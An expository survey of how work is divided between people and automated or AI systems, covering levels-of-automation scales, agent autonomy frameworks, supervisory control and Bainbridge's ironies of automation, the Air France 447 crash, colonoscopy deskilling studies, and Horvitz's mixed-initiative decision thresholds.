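Agents' overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers start delegating easier tasks. Suppose agents always succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of coding tasks. If researchers delegate 20 monitoring tasks and 80 coding tasks, the agents complete about 36 of the 100. If they later delegate 60 monitoring tasks and 40 coding tasks, the agents complete about 57. Calculating a separate rate for each kind of task removes most of this problem, but researchers might still be choosing easier tasks within each kind.

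A success rate alone doesn't settle who should do the task. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do it, *c* the time a person needs to check an agent's attempt, and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the agent tries first and the person redoes the failures, the person spends on average:

c + (1 − p) × T

Trying an agent first saves the person time on average whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*T*, where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *c* is the time it takes to check the agent's work, and *T* is the time the person would take to do the task. For a three-hour task with a half-hour check, the agent needs to succeed only 17 percent of the time. An agent that succeeds 25 percent of the time is therefore worth trying, even if the person is much more reliable. If the check takes an hour, the threshold rises to 33 percent, and it is faster for the person to do the task from the start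 than to try that agent. The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and that failed attempts do no damage. It also leaves out the price of the agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices.

So a modern list needs narrow tasks, a date, some estimate of how much effort checking takes, and a principled way to divide up the work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposed such a division for AI research, modelled on a long-standing system for classifying occupations. It has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output into these phases in September, high-level planning made up a minimal share. That is weak evidence that agents plan badly, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

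Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* examines the division of work in much finer detail. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation on a scale. Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February and about 26 percent by August, where leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Because Claude supplied many of the ratings of its own contribution, the figures would be more convincing if people had independently rated a sample of the same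 tasks.

De Winter and Dodou observe that detailed models of function allocation tend to apply only to narrow areas, whereas anyone can try the Fitts list on almost any job. Anthropic's 378 categories would not help a bank decide whether a person or a program should read an applicant's letter. The bank would have to test a particular program on its own files, time its officers as they check the results, and test again when it changes the program or the officers' work.

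## Levels of automation: how much of a decision the machine takes

When a person and a machine share a task, the designer has to decide how much the machine does. It could list the possible actions, recommend one, or carry one out and report it afterwards. A level of automation is a step on a scale of how much of a decision or action the machine takes over. The best-known scale has ten steps and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their robot arms from a distance.

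### From choosing to being informed

Suppose an operator on a ship wants a robot arm to pick up a lost instrument from the seabed, and the arm could grip it in several ways. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, reprint the ten levels. Applied to the choice of grip, they work like this:

| Level | What the computer does | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
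| 1 | Nothing | Chooses and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists every possible grip | Chooses from the full list |
| 3 | Offers a shortlist | Chooses from the shortlist |
| 4 | Recommends one grip | Chooses whether to use it |
| 5 | Makes the recommended grip if the operator agrees | Approves |
| 6 | Makes the grip unless the operator objects within a set time | Can veto |
| 7 | Makes the grip and always reports it | Hears about it afterwards |
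| 8 | Makes the grip and reports it if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Makes the grip and reports it only if the computer decides to | May never hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the operator | None |

The operator chooses the grip up to level 4, so levels 2 to 4 are decision support. At level 5 the operator approves the computer's choice, which puts the operator in the loop. At level 6 the operator can only veto that choice, which puts the operator on the loop. From level 7 upwards the arm moves before the operator hears anything, so the individual grip is fully automatic, although an operator who gets a report may be able to correct the next one.

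For a distracted operator, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the operator doesn't respond, the arm stays still at level 5 but moves at level 6. Gao and colleagues follow a grouping by O'Neill and others that hides this difference by classing both levels as partial autonomy. The grouping classes levels 1 to 4 as no autonomy and levels 7 to 10 as high autonomy.

The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the operator sees, levels 5 and 6 in whether the computer needs consent, and levels 7 to 10 in what the operator learns afterwards. An arm at level 10 has no more control over the grip than one at level 7, but its operator knows less. A single design can combine two levels, for instance by listing every grip and then making its preferred one if the operator hasn't chosen within 30 seconds.

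### Four stages, each with its own level

Sheridan later helped refine the scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a level of automation for each stage instead of a single overall level.

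Take a hospital program that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Its profile might look like this:

| Stage | Who does what | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The program reads the bedside monitors and test results, and a nurse enters whether the patient seems confused | Mostly automatic |
| Analysing it | The program turns the readings into a risk of sepsis | Fully automatic |
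| Selecting a decision | The program recommends an antibiotic, and the doctor decides whether to order it | Level 4 of the ten |
| Carrying it out | A nurse prepares and gives the drug | Manual |

The label "level 4 system" describes the decision correctly but leaves out how much the doctor already depends on the machine. The doctor can reject the antibiotic, but makes that choice based on a risk figure that the machine calculated on its own.

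Now suppose the hospital changes only the decision stage, from level 4 to level 6. The program orders the antibiotic itself unless the doctor cancels within 15 minutes. The doctor is now on the loop, and has to ask whether there is a reason to stop the treatment, such as an allergy, rather than whether the patient needs it. The nurse's work hasn't changed, but the nurse is now the only person who must act before the patient gets the drug, and may be the last person able to catch a mistake.

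The change also affects which mistakes happen when nobody responds. Suppose the program raises 100 alerts in a month, 20 of them for patients who have sepsis, and the doctors are too busy to answer ten of the 100. At level 4, about two patients with sepsis go untreated. At level 6, those two get their antibiotic, but so do about eight patients who don't need it. If nothing else changes, level 6 is better as long as leaving one sepsis patient untreated does more than four times as much harm as one unnecessary treatment.

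However, doctors who know that the order will go out anyway may answer fewer alerts. If they answer only half, about 40 patients without sepsis will be due to receive a drug they don't need, unless a nurse steps in. The profile shows a designer where to look for such effects, but the designer has to measure how large they are.

### Does more automation mean less control?

The ten-level scale assumes that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls this one-dimensional view "mind-limiting" and objects that the four stages and the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE)'s six levels for self-driving cars retain it. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions. A piano offers much control and little automation, an airbag offers the reverse, and a mousetrap offers little of either. It is often best for a design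 to be high in both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure and steadies the image, while the user frames the picture, can tap a different point to focus on, and decides when to shoot.

Shneiderman compares four designs for delivering pain relief after surgery. A simple drip releases a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation and no control for the patient. A more automated pump chooses the dose based on sensor readings, but sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient request a dose, and a lockout of typically six to ten minutes prevents an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred pump keeps the trigger and adds machine learning to adjust the dose to the patient and the disease. The ten levels can't easily represent this change, because it increases automation without removing the trigger.

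The Boeing 737 MAX shows that designers can take control away from people unnecessarily. Its automatic flight-control system, MCAS, relied on a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed that the system could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override. Describing the system and teaching the override would have given pilots more control without reducing automation in normal flight.

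The claim that human control and automation can both be high is harder to defend when a person's request conflicts with the machine's limits. Suppose a patient with Shneiderman's preferred pump is in severe pain and presses the trigger four minutes after the last dose. If the pump withholds the medication, the machine has made the decision. Shneiderman would have the pump explain the limit, but the patient still wouldn't get the dose. If the patient can override the pump, its protection against overdose is only advisory. Control and automation are both high for the pump as a whole because they cover different decisions: the patient decides when to ask, and the pump determines how much to give and when to refuse. But either the patient or the pump must determine whether a disputed dose is given.

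Speed creates the same conflict even without a disagreement. Shneiderman accepts that with airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, a person has no time to intervene. The operator of the C-RAM system had about half a second to stop it from firing at an incoming shell. If a designer lengthened that to ten seconds, the shell might land before the system fired. People still control the policy, such as where to place the weapon and when to switch it on, but they have very little control over each shot. Shneiderman asks for extensive testing and monitoring of such systems.

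Shneiderman is therefore right about whole systems, but the ten levels correctly describe single decisions that are contested or very fast. Shneiderman never claims that every design can combine high human control with high automation, and concedes that neither can yet be measured objectively. Until they can, a designer who says a product has both is giving an opinion.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already criticised levels of automation in 2012. Shneiderman quotes its report, which called them attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. For example, a drone might hold its altitude automatically, propose a route for approval and leave the choice of target to a person. An engineer couldn't tell from the label "level 6 drone" which of these functions to work on. Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels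 "more seriously than were expected".

Levels of automation are also poor predictors of what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the human-factors researcher David Kaber that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions don't match real-life observations. Schrills and Franke (2026) similarly argue in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* that such models can describe a design but fall short of showing how it affects behaviour. In the sepsis example, the outcome depended on how many alerts the doctors would answer, which a level of automation does not specify.

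### New scales for AI agents

Levels survived these criticisms partly because they give people a common vocabulary. The six SAE levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) credit the SAE levels with making discussions of policy and progress clearer, and want similar "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks).

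"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper, rates a system's capability separately from its autonomy. The autonomy scale has six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. A consultant does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. An expert leads the work while a person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks, and an agent is fully autonomous. The paper says greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels without forcing anyone to use them. For example, a driving school might still want a car with no automation after self-driving cars have become common.

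Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They name each level after the user's role. To show how much a developer can vary that role, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, that receives a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

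- **L1, operator:** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises documents and completes lines of code.
- **L2, collaborator:** The user edits the agent's plan and the two divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **L3, consultant:** The agent leads and asks for the user's views. The user can request changes but may not be able to make them directly.
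- **L4, approver:** The agent shows its plan without asking for comments. It comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent to something consequential.
- **L5, observer:** The agent produces the whole report. The user can read a log of its activity and has an emergency off-switch.

These are sketches of possible designs, not experiments, but they make the separation plausible. A developer can always add a step where a capable agent must ask. Giving a weak agent more autonomy is harder, because removing that step only lets it fail unattended.

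Feng and colleagues' proposed test of autonomy partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help from a user. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it does. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed. An agent that stopped because its developer made it ask permission could therefore get the same level as one that lacked a skill, though an evaluator might be able to distinguish them from the log of what the user did.

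These scales also use the same names differently. Morris and colleagues call the AI the consultant, whereas Feng and colleagues give that name to the user, at a level where the AI does far more of the work. The term "agent" is more confusing still, because Morris and colleagues reserve it for full autonomy, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that this differs from the historical meaning and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Shneiderman would drop "collaborator", arguing that computers are not teammates and that the word blurs who is responsible.

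*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that researchers should describe progress with one framework instead of several overlapping ones, and adopts six levels for scientific work. It warns that these levels describe how much people intervene and do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. A program that runs experiments all night without supervision may still be investigating an uninteresting question.

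### What workers said they wanted

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reverses the scale to measure how much human involvement a task needs. At H1 on its Human Agency Scale, the AI does the task entirely by itself. At H2 it needs minimal human input for the best results. H3 is an equal partnership that outperforms either alone. At H4 the AI needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. Because H3 is defined by both how the work is shared and how well it turns out, the scale has no level for an equal partnership that does worse than the AI alone.

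Between January and May 2025, the Stanford team asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations to rate 844 tasks that people do on computers. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. The team also asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks.

The workers were fairly open to automation. They rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do so completely, and for 46 percent of tasks the average rating was above the midpoint. Their most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, the share of tasks was only 17 percent, and some workers would happily give up tedious administration but not creating content.

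On the Human Agency Scale, H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts did for 47.5 percent of tasks, the same level for 26.9 percent, and a lower level for the remaining quarter. Editors were the only occupation whose workers mostly chose H5. The experts mostly chose H5 for mathematicians and aerospace engineers, though the rating for mathematicians already looks dated because AI systems have since proved new theorems.

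Shao and colleagues present the workers' ratings as the level of involvement that workers desire, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who chose H3 may have wanted a partnership or may have expected the AI to make mistakes. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because the most common worry was that the AI would be inaccurate or unreliable, shared by 45 percent of the workers who expressed worries. If it is correct, the preference for partnership could weaken as the systems improve. The question about automation is better evidence of what workers want, because they were told to assume that the AI could do the whole task.

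Averages conceal a lot of disagreement about how much automation workers want. After the researchers adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5 percent of the remaining variation. Two people who do the same task may therefore want quite different things from a machine, so an employer has reason to ask its own staff before relying on the average for their occupation.

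### One bug fix on every scale

Suppose an online shop sometimes refunds too little tax. A programmer gives the bug report to a coding agent, which finds the fault, rewrites the code, tests it and submits the change. The change goes live only when the programmer approves it. Later, the company removes the approval step, and the agent deploys its fixes itself and reports them.

| Scale | With approval | Without approval |
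|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 | 7 |
| Morris and colleagues | 4, expert | 5, agent |
| Feng and colleagues | L4, approver | L5, observer, unless the agent still asks for help when stuck |
| Shao and colleagues | H1 or H2 | No change |

The agent is at level 4 by Morris and colleagues' definitions, because it leads and the programmer gives feedback. But their table puts programming with a code-generating model at level 2, because in 2023 such models mostly wrote code when asked. Someone who relies on that example will therefore place the agent two levels too low.

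Only the final step fits clearly into one of the ten levels. While the agent works on its own copy of the code, it changes files without asking, which is level 7 or 8. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) deals with this by defining five levels for software work and matching each to a range of Sheridan and Verplank's levels.

Dropping the approval step doesn't change Shao and colleagues' rating, because the rating describes the task and the bug is no easier to fix. If the company instead keeps the approval step but buys a better agent, the task might move from H2 to H1 while the programmer remains an approver. The experts already rated computer programmers' tasks as mostly H1 in early 2025. They were judging what an agent could finish alone, so a company that took the ratings as advice to remove the approval step would still need to know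 how much harm a wrong fix might do.

Some authors want to use levels to manage that risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. But one of their examples counts against relying on the level alone. If an L4 agent can earn money by itself after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an L5 agent, which needs no approval. The shop's agent is at L4 whether the programmer reads every line of the fix or approves it unread.

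## Supervisory control: people who watch and take over

Under supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and takes over when it fails. Airline pilots work this way for most of a long flight, as do many operators of power stations and chemical plants. A level of automation specifies whether a person may stop or replace the machine, but not whether they will manage to do so, and this difference matters most under supervisory control. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement requires people to do something they can't.

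### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often think of operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks nobody worked out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. They also have to monitor the automatic system, and take over or call a more experienced colleague if it isn't working.

The first difficulty is keeping watch. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies as evidence that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. If a plant fails twice a year, the operator will probably not be watching closely when it does.

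Taking over is harder still, because it requires manual skill. Suppose the temperature in a chemical reactor responds to the cooling valve only after two minutes. A practised operator turns the valve slightly and waits. An operator who has spent a year watching a computer do this may turn it too far, see no change, turn it further, and then have to turn it back when the temperature plunges. This operator will find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from bad handling.

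Taking over also requires knowing how the process behaves in general and what it is doing now. People retain general knowledge by using it and seeing the results, so what they learn only in a classroom doesn't last. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to an emergency has no time for that.

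Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control can do.

Automation can make a plant safer even if its operators lose practice, though by less than a designer might expect. Suppose a plant run by hand has 20 dangerous faults a year and its practised operators recover from 95 percent of them, which leaves one accident a year. Automation cuts the faults to two, but the operators, now out of practice, recover from only 60 percent, which leaves 0.8 accidents a year. A designer who assumed that the operators would stay as good as before would have predicted 0.1.

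Bainbridge also argues that monitoring a computer's decisions is "an impossible task", even for a fully alert and practised operator. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should settle which ones to accept.

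This objection goes too far where recognising a bad result is easier than making a good decision. An operator who couldn't calculate the best temperature for a reaction can still see that the reactor is about to boil over. But the objection holds where the first clear sign of a bad decision is the damage itself.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who take over a task after watching a machine do it tend to perform it worse than people who have been doing it themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and often attribute it to a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

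Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the explanation in 1995, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. They varied how much of the decision the program took over, then made the program fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss came mainly from a shift from active to passive processing. In their view, people understand a situation better when they work out an answer than when they read one. If they are right, keeping operators alert would solve only part of the problem.

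A later experiment with a simulated weapons task had a similar result. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target and they released the weapon themselves than when the computer did everything.

The broadest evidence comes from Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), who pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They rated each design's degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes over later stages of the work or more of any one stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness declined and people coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information. Testing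 a system only while the automation works will therefore show its benefits but not how much worse people cope when it fails.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt such experiments as well as levels of automation, because they agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they consider the behaviour of complex systems essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to assume that a laboratory effect will be the same size in a nuclear control room. It is a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the effect, since real operators have more to keep track of than participants in an experiment.

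The loss of situation awareness also depends on what people do with their free attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review, found that drivers were less aware of the situation than in manual driving when they turned to other tasks. Drivers can look away from the road in a highly automated car, but they still have to watch it when using adaptive cruise control, which only manages speed and distance.

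### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in its final report (2012). The autopilot was flying at 35,000 feet, and the captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. Counting from that moment:

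- **0 seconds:** The copilot on the right says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. The speed on the left display soon drops from about 275 knots to 60.
- **11 seconds:** The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". The pilot flying swings the stick from side to side, nearly as far as it goes.
- **31 seconds:** The left display shows the correct speed again. The aircraft is still climbing.
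- **46 seconds:** A continuous stall warning begins.
- **97 seconds:** The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- **263 seconds:** The recordings stop.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot flying mostly kept raising it. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never referred to it or to the stall. It then stopped because the speed readings had become invalid, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled and the danger was growing. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

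The accident fits Bainbridge's account of takeover much better than her account of monitoring. The copilots noticed the disconnection at once, and four minutes earlier one of them had warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence. But they didn't understand what the aircraft was doing, or have time to work it out. The pilot flying had logged 61 hours in the previous 30 days but only one landing and two take-offs. The BEA's figures don't show how many of those hours he flew by hand, though long cruises on autopilot offer little practice. He had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed four months before the accident, but the BEA found that neither copilot had received high-altitude training in either unreliable airspeed or manual flying.

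AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's list of causes, which includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The pilots weren't the only ones who had made mistakes. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes were deficient, and modifications had begun two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to make the change mandatory. Bainbridge had warned that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and the crew had less than five minutes to deal with one that others already knew about.

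### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

Colonoscopy provides better data than a single crash on how much skill people lose through automation, and how often, because the same doctors examine some patients with AI and others without it. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor inspects the bowel. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can develop into cancer).

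In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on the AI's marks become less focused without them.

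But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

The hardest figure to explain is the 25.3 percent detection rate with AI switched on, which was higher than the doctors' rate without AI in the same months but lower than their rate before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues infer that AI may have looked good in earlier trials partly because doctors in the comparison group had already lost some skill through using it. A study of US veterans' hospitals counts against this as a general explanation, because its comparison group worked at hospitals without the devices.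 *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. In Poland, a change in patients or workload may have lowered the rates both with and without AI, so loss of skill may explain only part of the six-point drop, or none of it.

Other critics accepted the drop but disputed what it meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, called it "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and give their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

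In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
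|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24 percent lower odds to 12 percent higher. That is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with a lasting one as large as the Polish estimate. However, AI hadn't improved these doctors' detection in the first place, so they may not have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors gained many months of practice during the trial, which could hide a loss.

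Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their loss might disappear once the AI is gone. A Japanese study makes this explanation less likely. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and found no decline in the rooms without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered only one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI.

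Detection rates may also fail to show how often doctors find the most serious growths. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that the AI's marks may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths.

On balance, the evidence is against a large and lasting loss of skill, at least over the periods studied. But the Polish and Japanese doctors continued to examine some patients without AI, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using it after a limited number of examinations. None of these studies tested Bainbridge's concern, which was about operators who might go for years without doing the work themselves.

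### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge proposed a remedy for each difficulty and usually pointed out its weakness. For operators whose attention lapses, she recommended alarms, and even "alarms on alarms", since somebody has to notice when the alarm system breaks. Having operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An alarm can alert operators to a problem without identifying it. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes the 2010 rupture of an oil pipeline in Michigan. Alarms alerted the control room almost immediately, but for more than 17 hours the operators attributed them to a harmless break in the flow, and they twice pumped in more oil to close the gap. Their supervisors agreed with the diagnosis, which supports Bainbridge's warning that a supervisor who is out of practice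 can't take over either.

An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge wanted such systems to fail obviously and to check for unusual movements in what they control. Strauch recounts how the autopilot of a Boeing 747 steered harder and harder against the pull of a failed engine, then disconnected when it reached its limit. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the crew regained control.

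Automatic shutdown removes the need for a person to take over. It suits a process that is simple and cheap to stop, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Where a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the plant.

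To preserve their skill, operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some would be glad to. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors likewise have scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI. However, practising on real patients can harm them. If AI finds adenomas that doctors miss, doctors working without it will miss some that it would have found.

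Operators can practice safely in simulators, but nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, make a similar point about written procedures, which cover only the situations their writers imagined. They argue that systems work largely because people depart from the plan when it doesn't fit, so training people only to comply can remove the ability to adapt that they need in an emergency. Good training is also expensive, and Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

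To help operators check a computer that makes better decisions than they do, Bainbridge suggested having it use methods and work at a speed they can follow. This loses some of the efficiency that justified buying the computer.

Bainbridge's last proposal was to keep the person in control and have the computer help, for instance by giving advice, catching errors or taking over some tasks when there is too much to do. The person then stays in practice and knows the current state of the process. But help can add work. In one study she cites, operators did worse with the computer's aid because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. This suggests offering help mainly when the workload is high, so the division of work has to change during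 the job. The operator must then always know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will be like a team in which nobody is sure who is responsible for what.

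## Mixed initiative: sharing control as the work proceeds

Bainbridge's idea of helping operators mainly when they are busy requires a way to pass work back and forth. A mixed-initiative system provides one by letting either the person or the machine start, interrupt or hand over a step. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes such a system as continuously deciding who should act, when to act and how strongly to intervene.

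Suppose someone uses a program to arrange a meeting with three colleagues. Under fixed allocation, the designer decides in advance that the program lists the free times and the user picks one. An ordinary chatbot is more flexible because the user can hand it any part of the job. It may reply with a question, but if a colleague cancels overnight, it does nothing until the user writes again. In this arrangement the user always leads, an assumption that *Proactive AI* (2026) rejects. A mixed-initiative assistant could detect the cancellation and propose another time. The user could accept the proposal, ignore it, or open the calendar and finish the job by hand.

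An assistant that can start a step on its own may start one nobody wants, so its designer has to decide when it should act on a guess.

### Acting, asking or staying out of the way

In the 1990s some researchers wanted software agents that would act for the user, while others wanted better ways for users to control programs directly. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought a good design could do both. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) explains how, using the example of LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email and calendar program.

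When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in. The user could then correct the draft and save it. If LookOut couldn't identify the day, it showed the most relevant week instead.

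To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Take these illustrative values:

| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

Missing a wanted action scores 0.3 instead of 0 because the user can still open the calendar by hand. If *p* is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utilities are:

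Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Doing nothing: p × 0.3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.7p

Acting is better when *p* is greater than 1 − 0.7*p*, or when *p* exceeds 1/1.7 (about 0.59). LookOut should therefore leave the user alone when an email has a probability of 0.5.

If *c* is the utility lost by acting when the user doesn't want it, and *b* is the utility gained by acting when the user does, the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *b*). Here that is 1/(1 + 0.7), or about 0.59. The threshold changes with the situation. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar covers less of what the user is reading. If that raises the unwanted calendar's utility from 0 to 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.46. Someone concentrating hard on another task would be more annoyed by the interruption, so the threshold should rise.

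Horvitz also let users set the threshold directly. A user who chooses 0.9 implicitly treats an unwanted calendar as nine times as bad as having to open a wanted one by hand.

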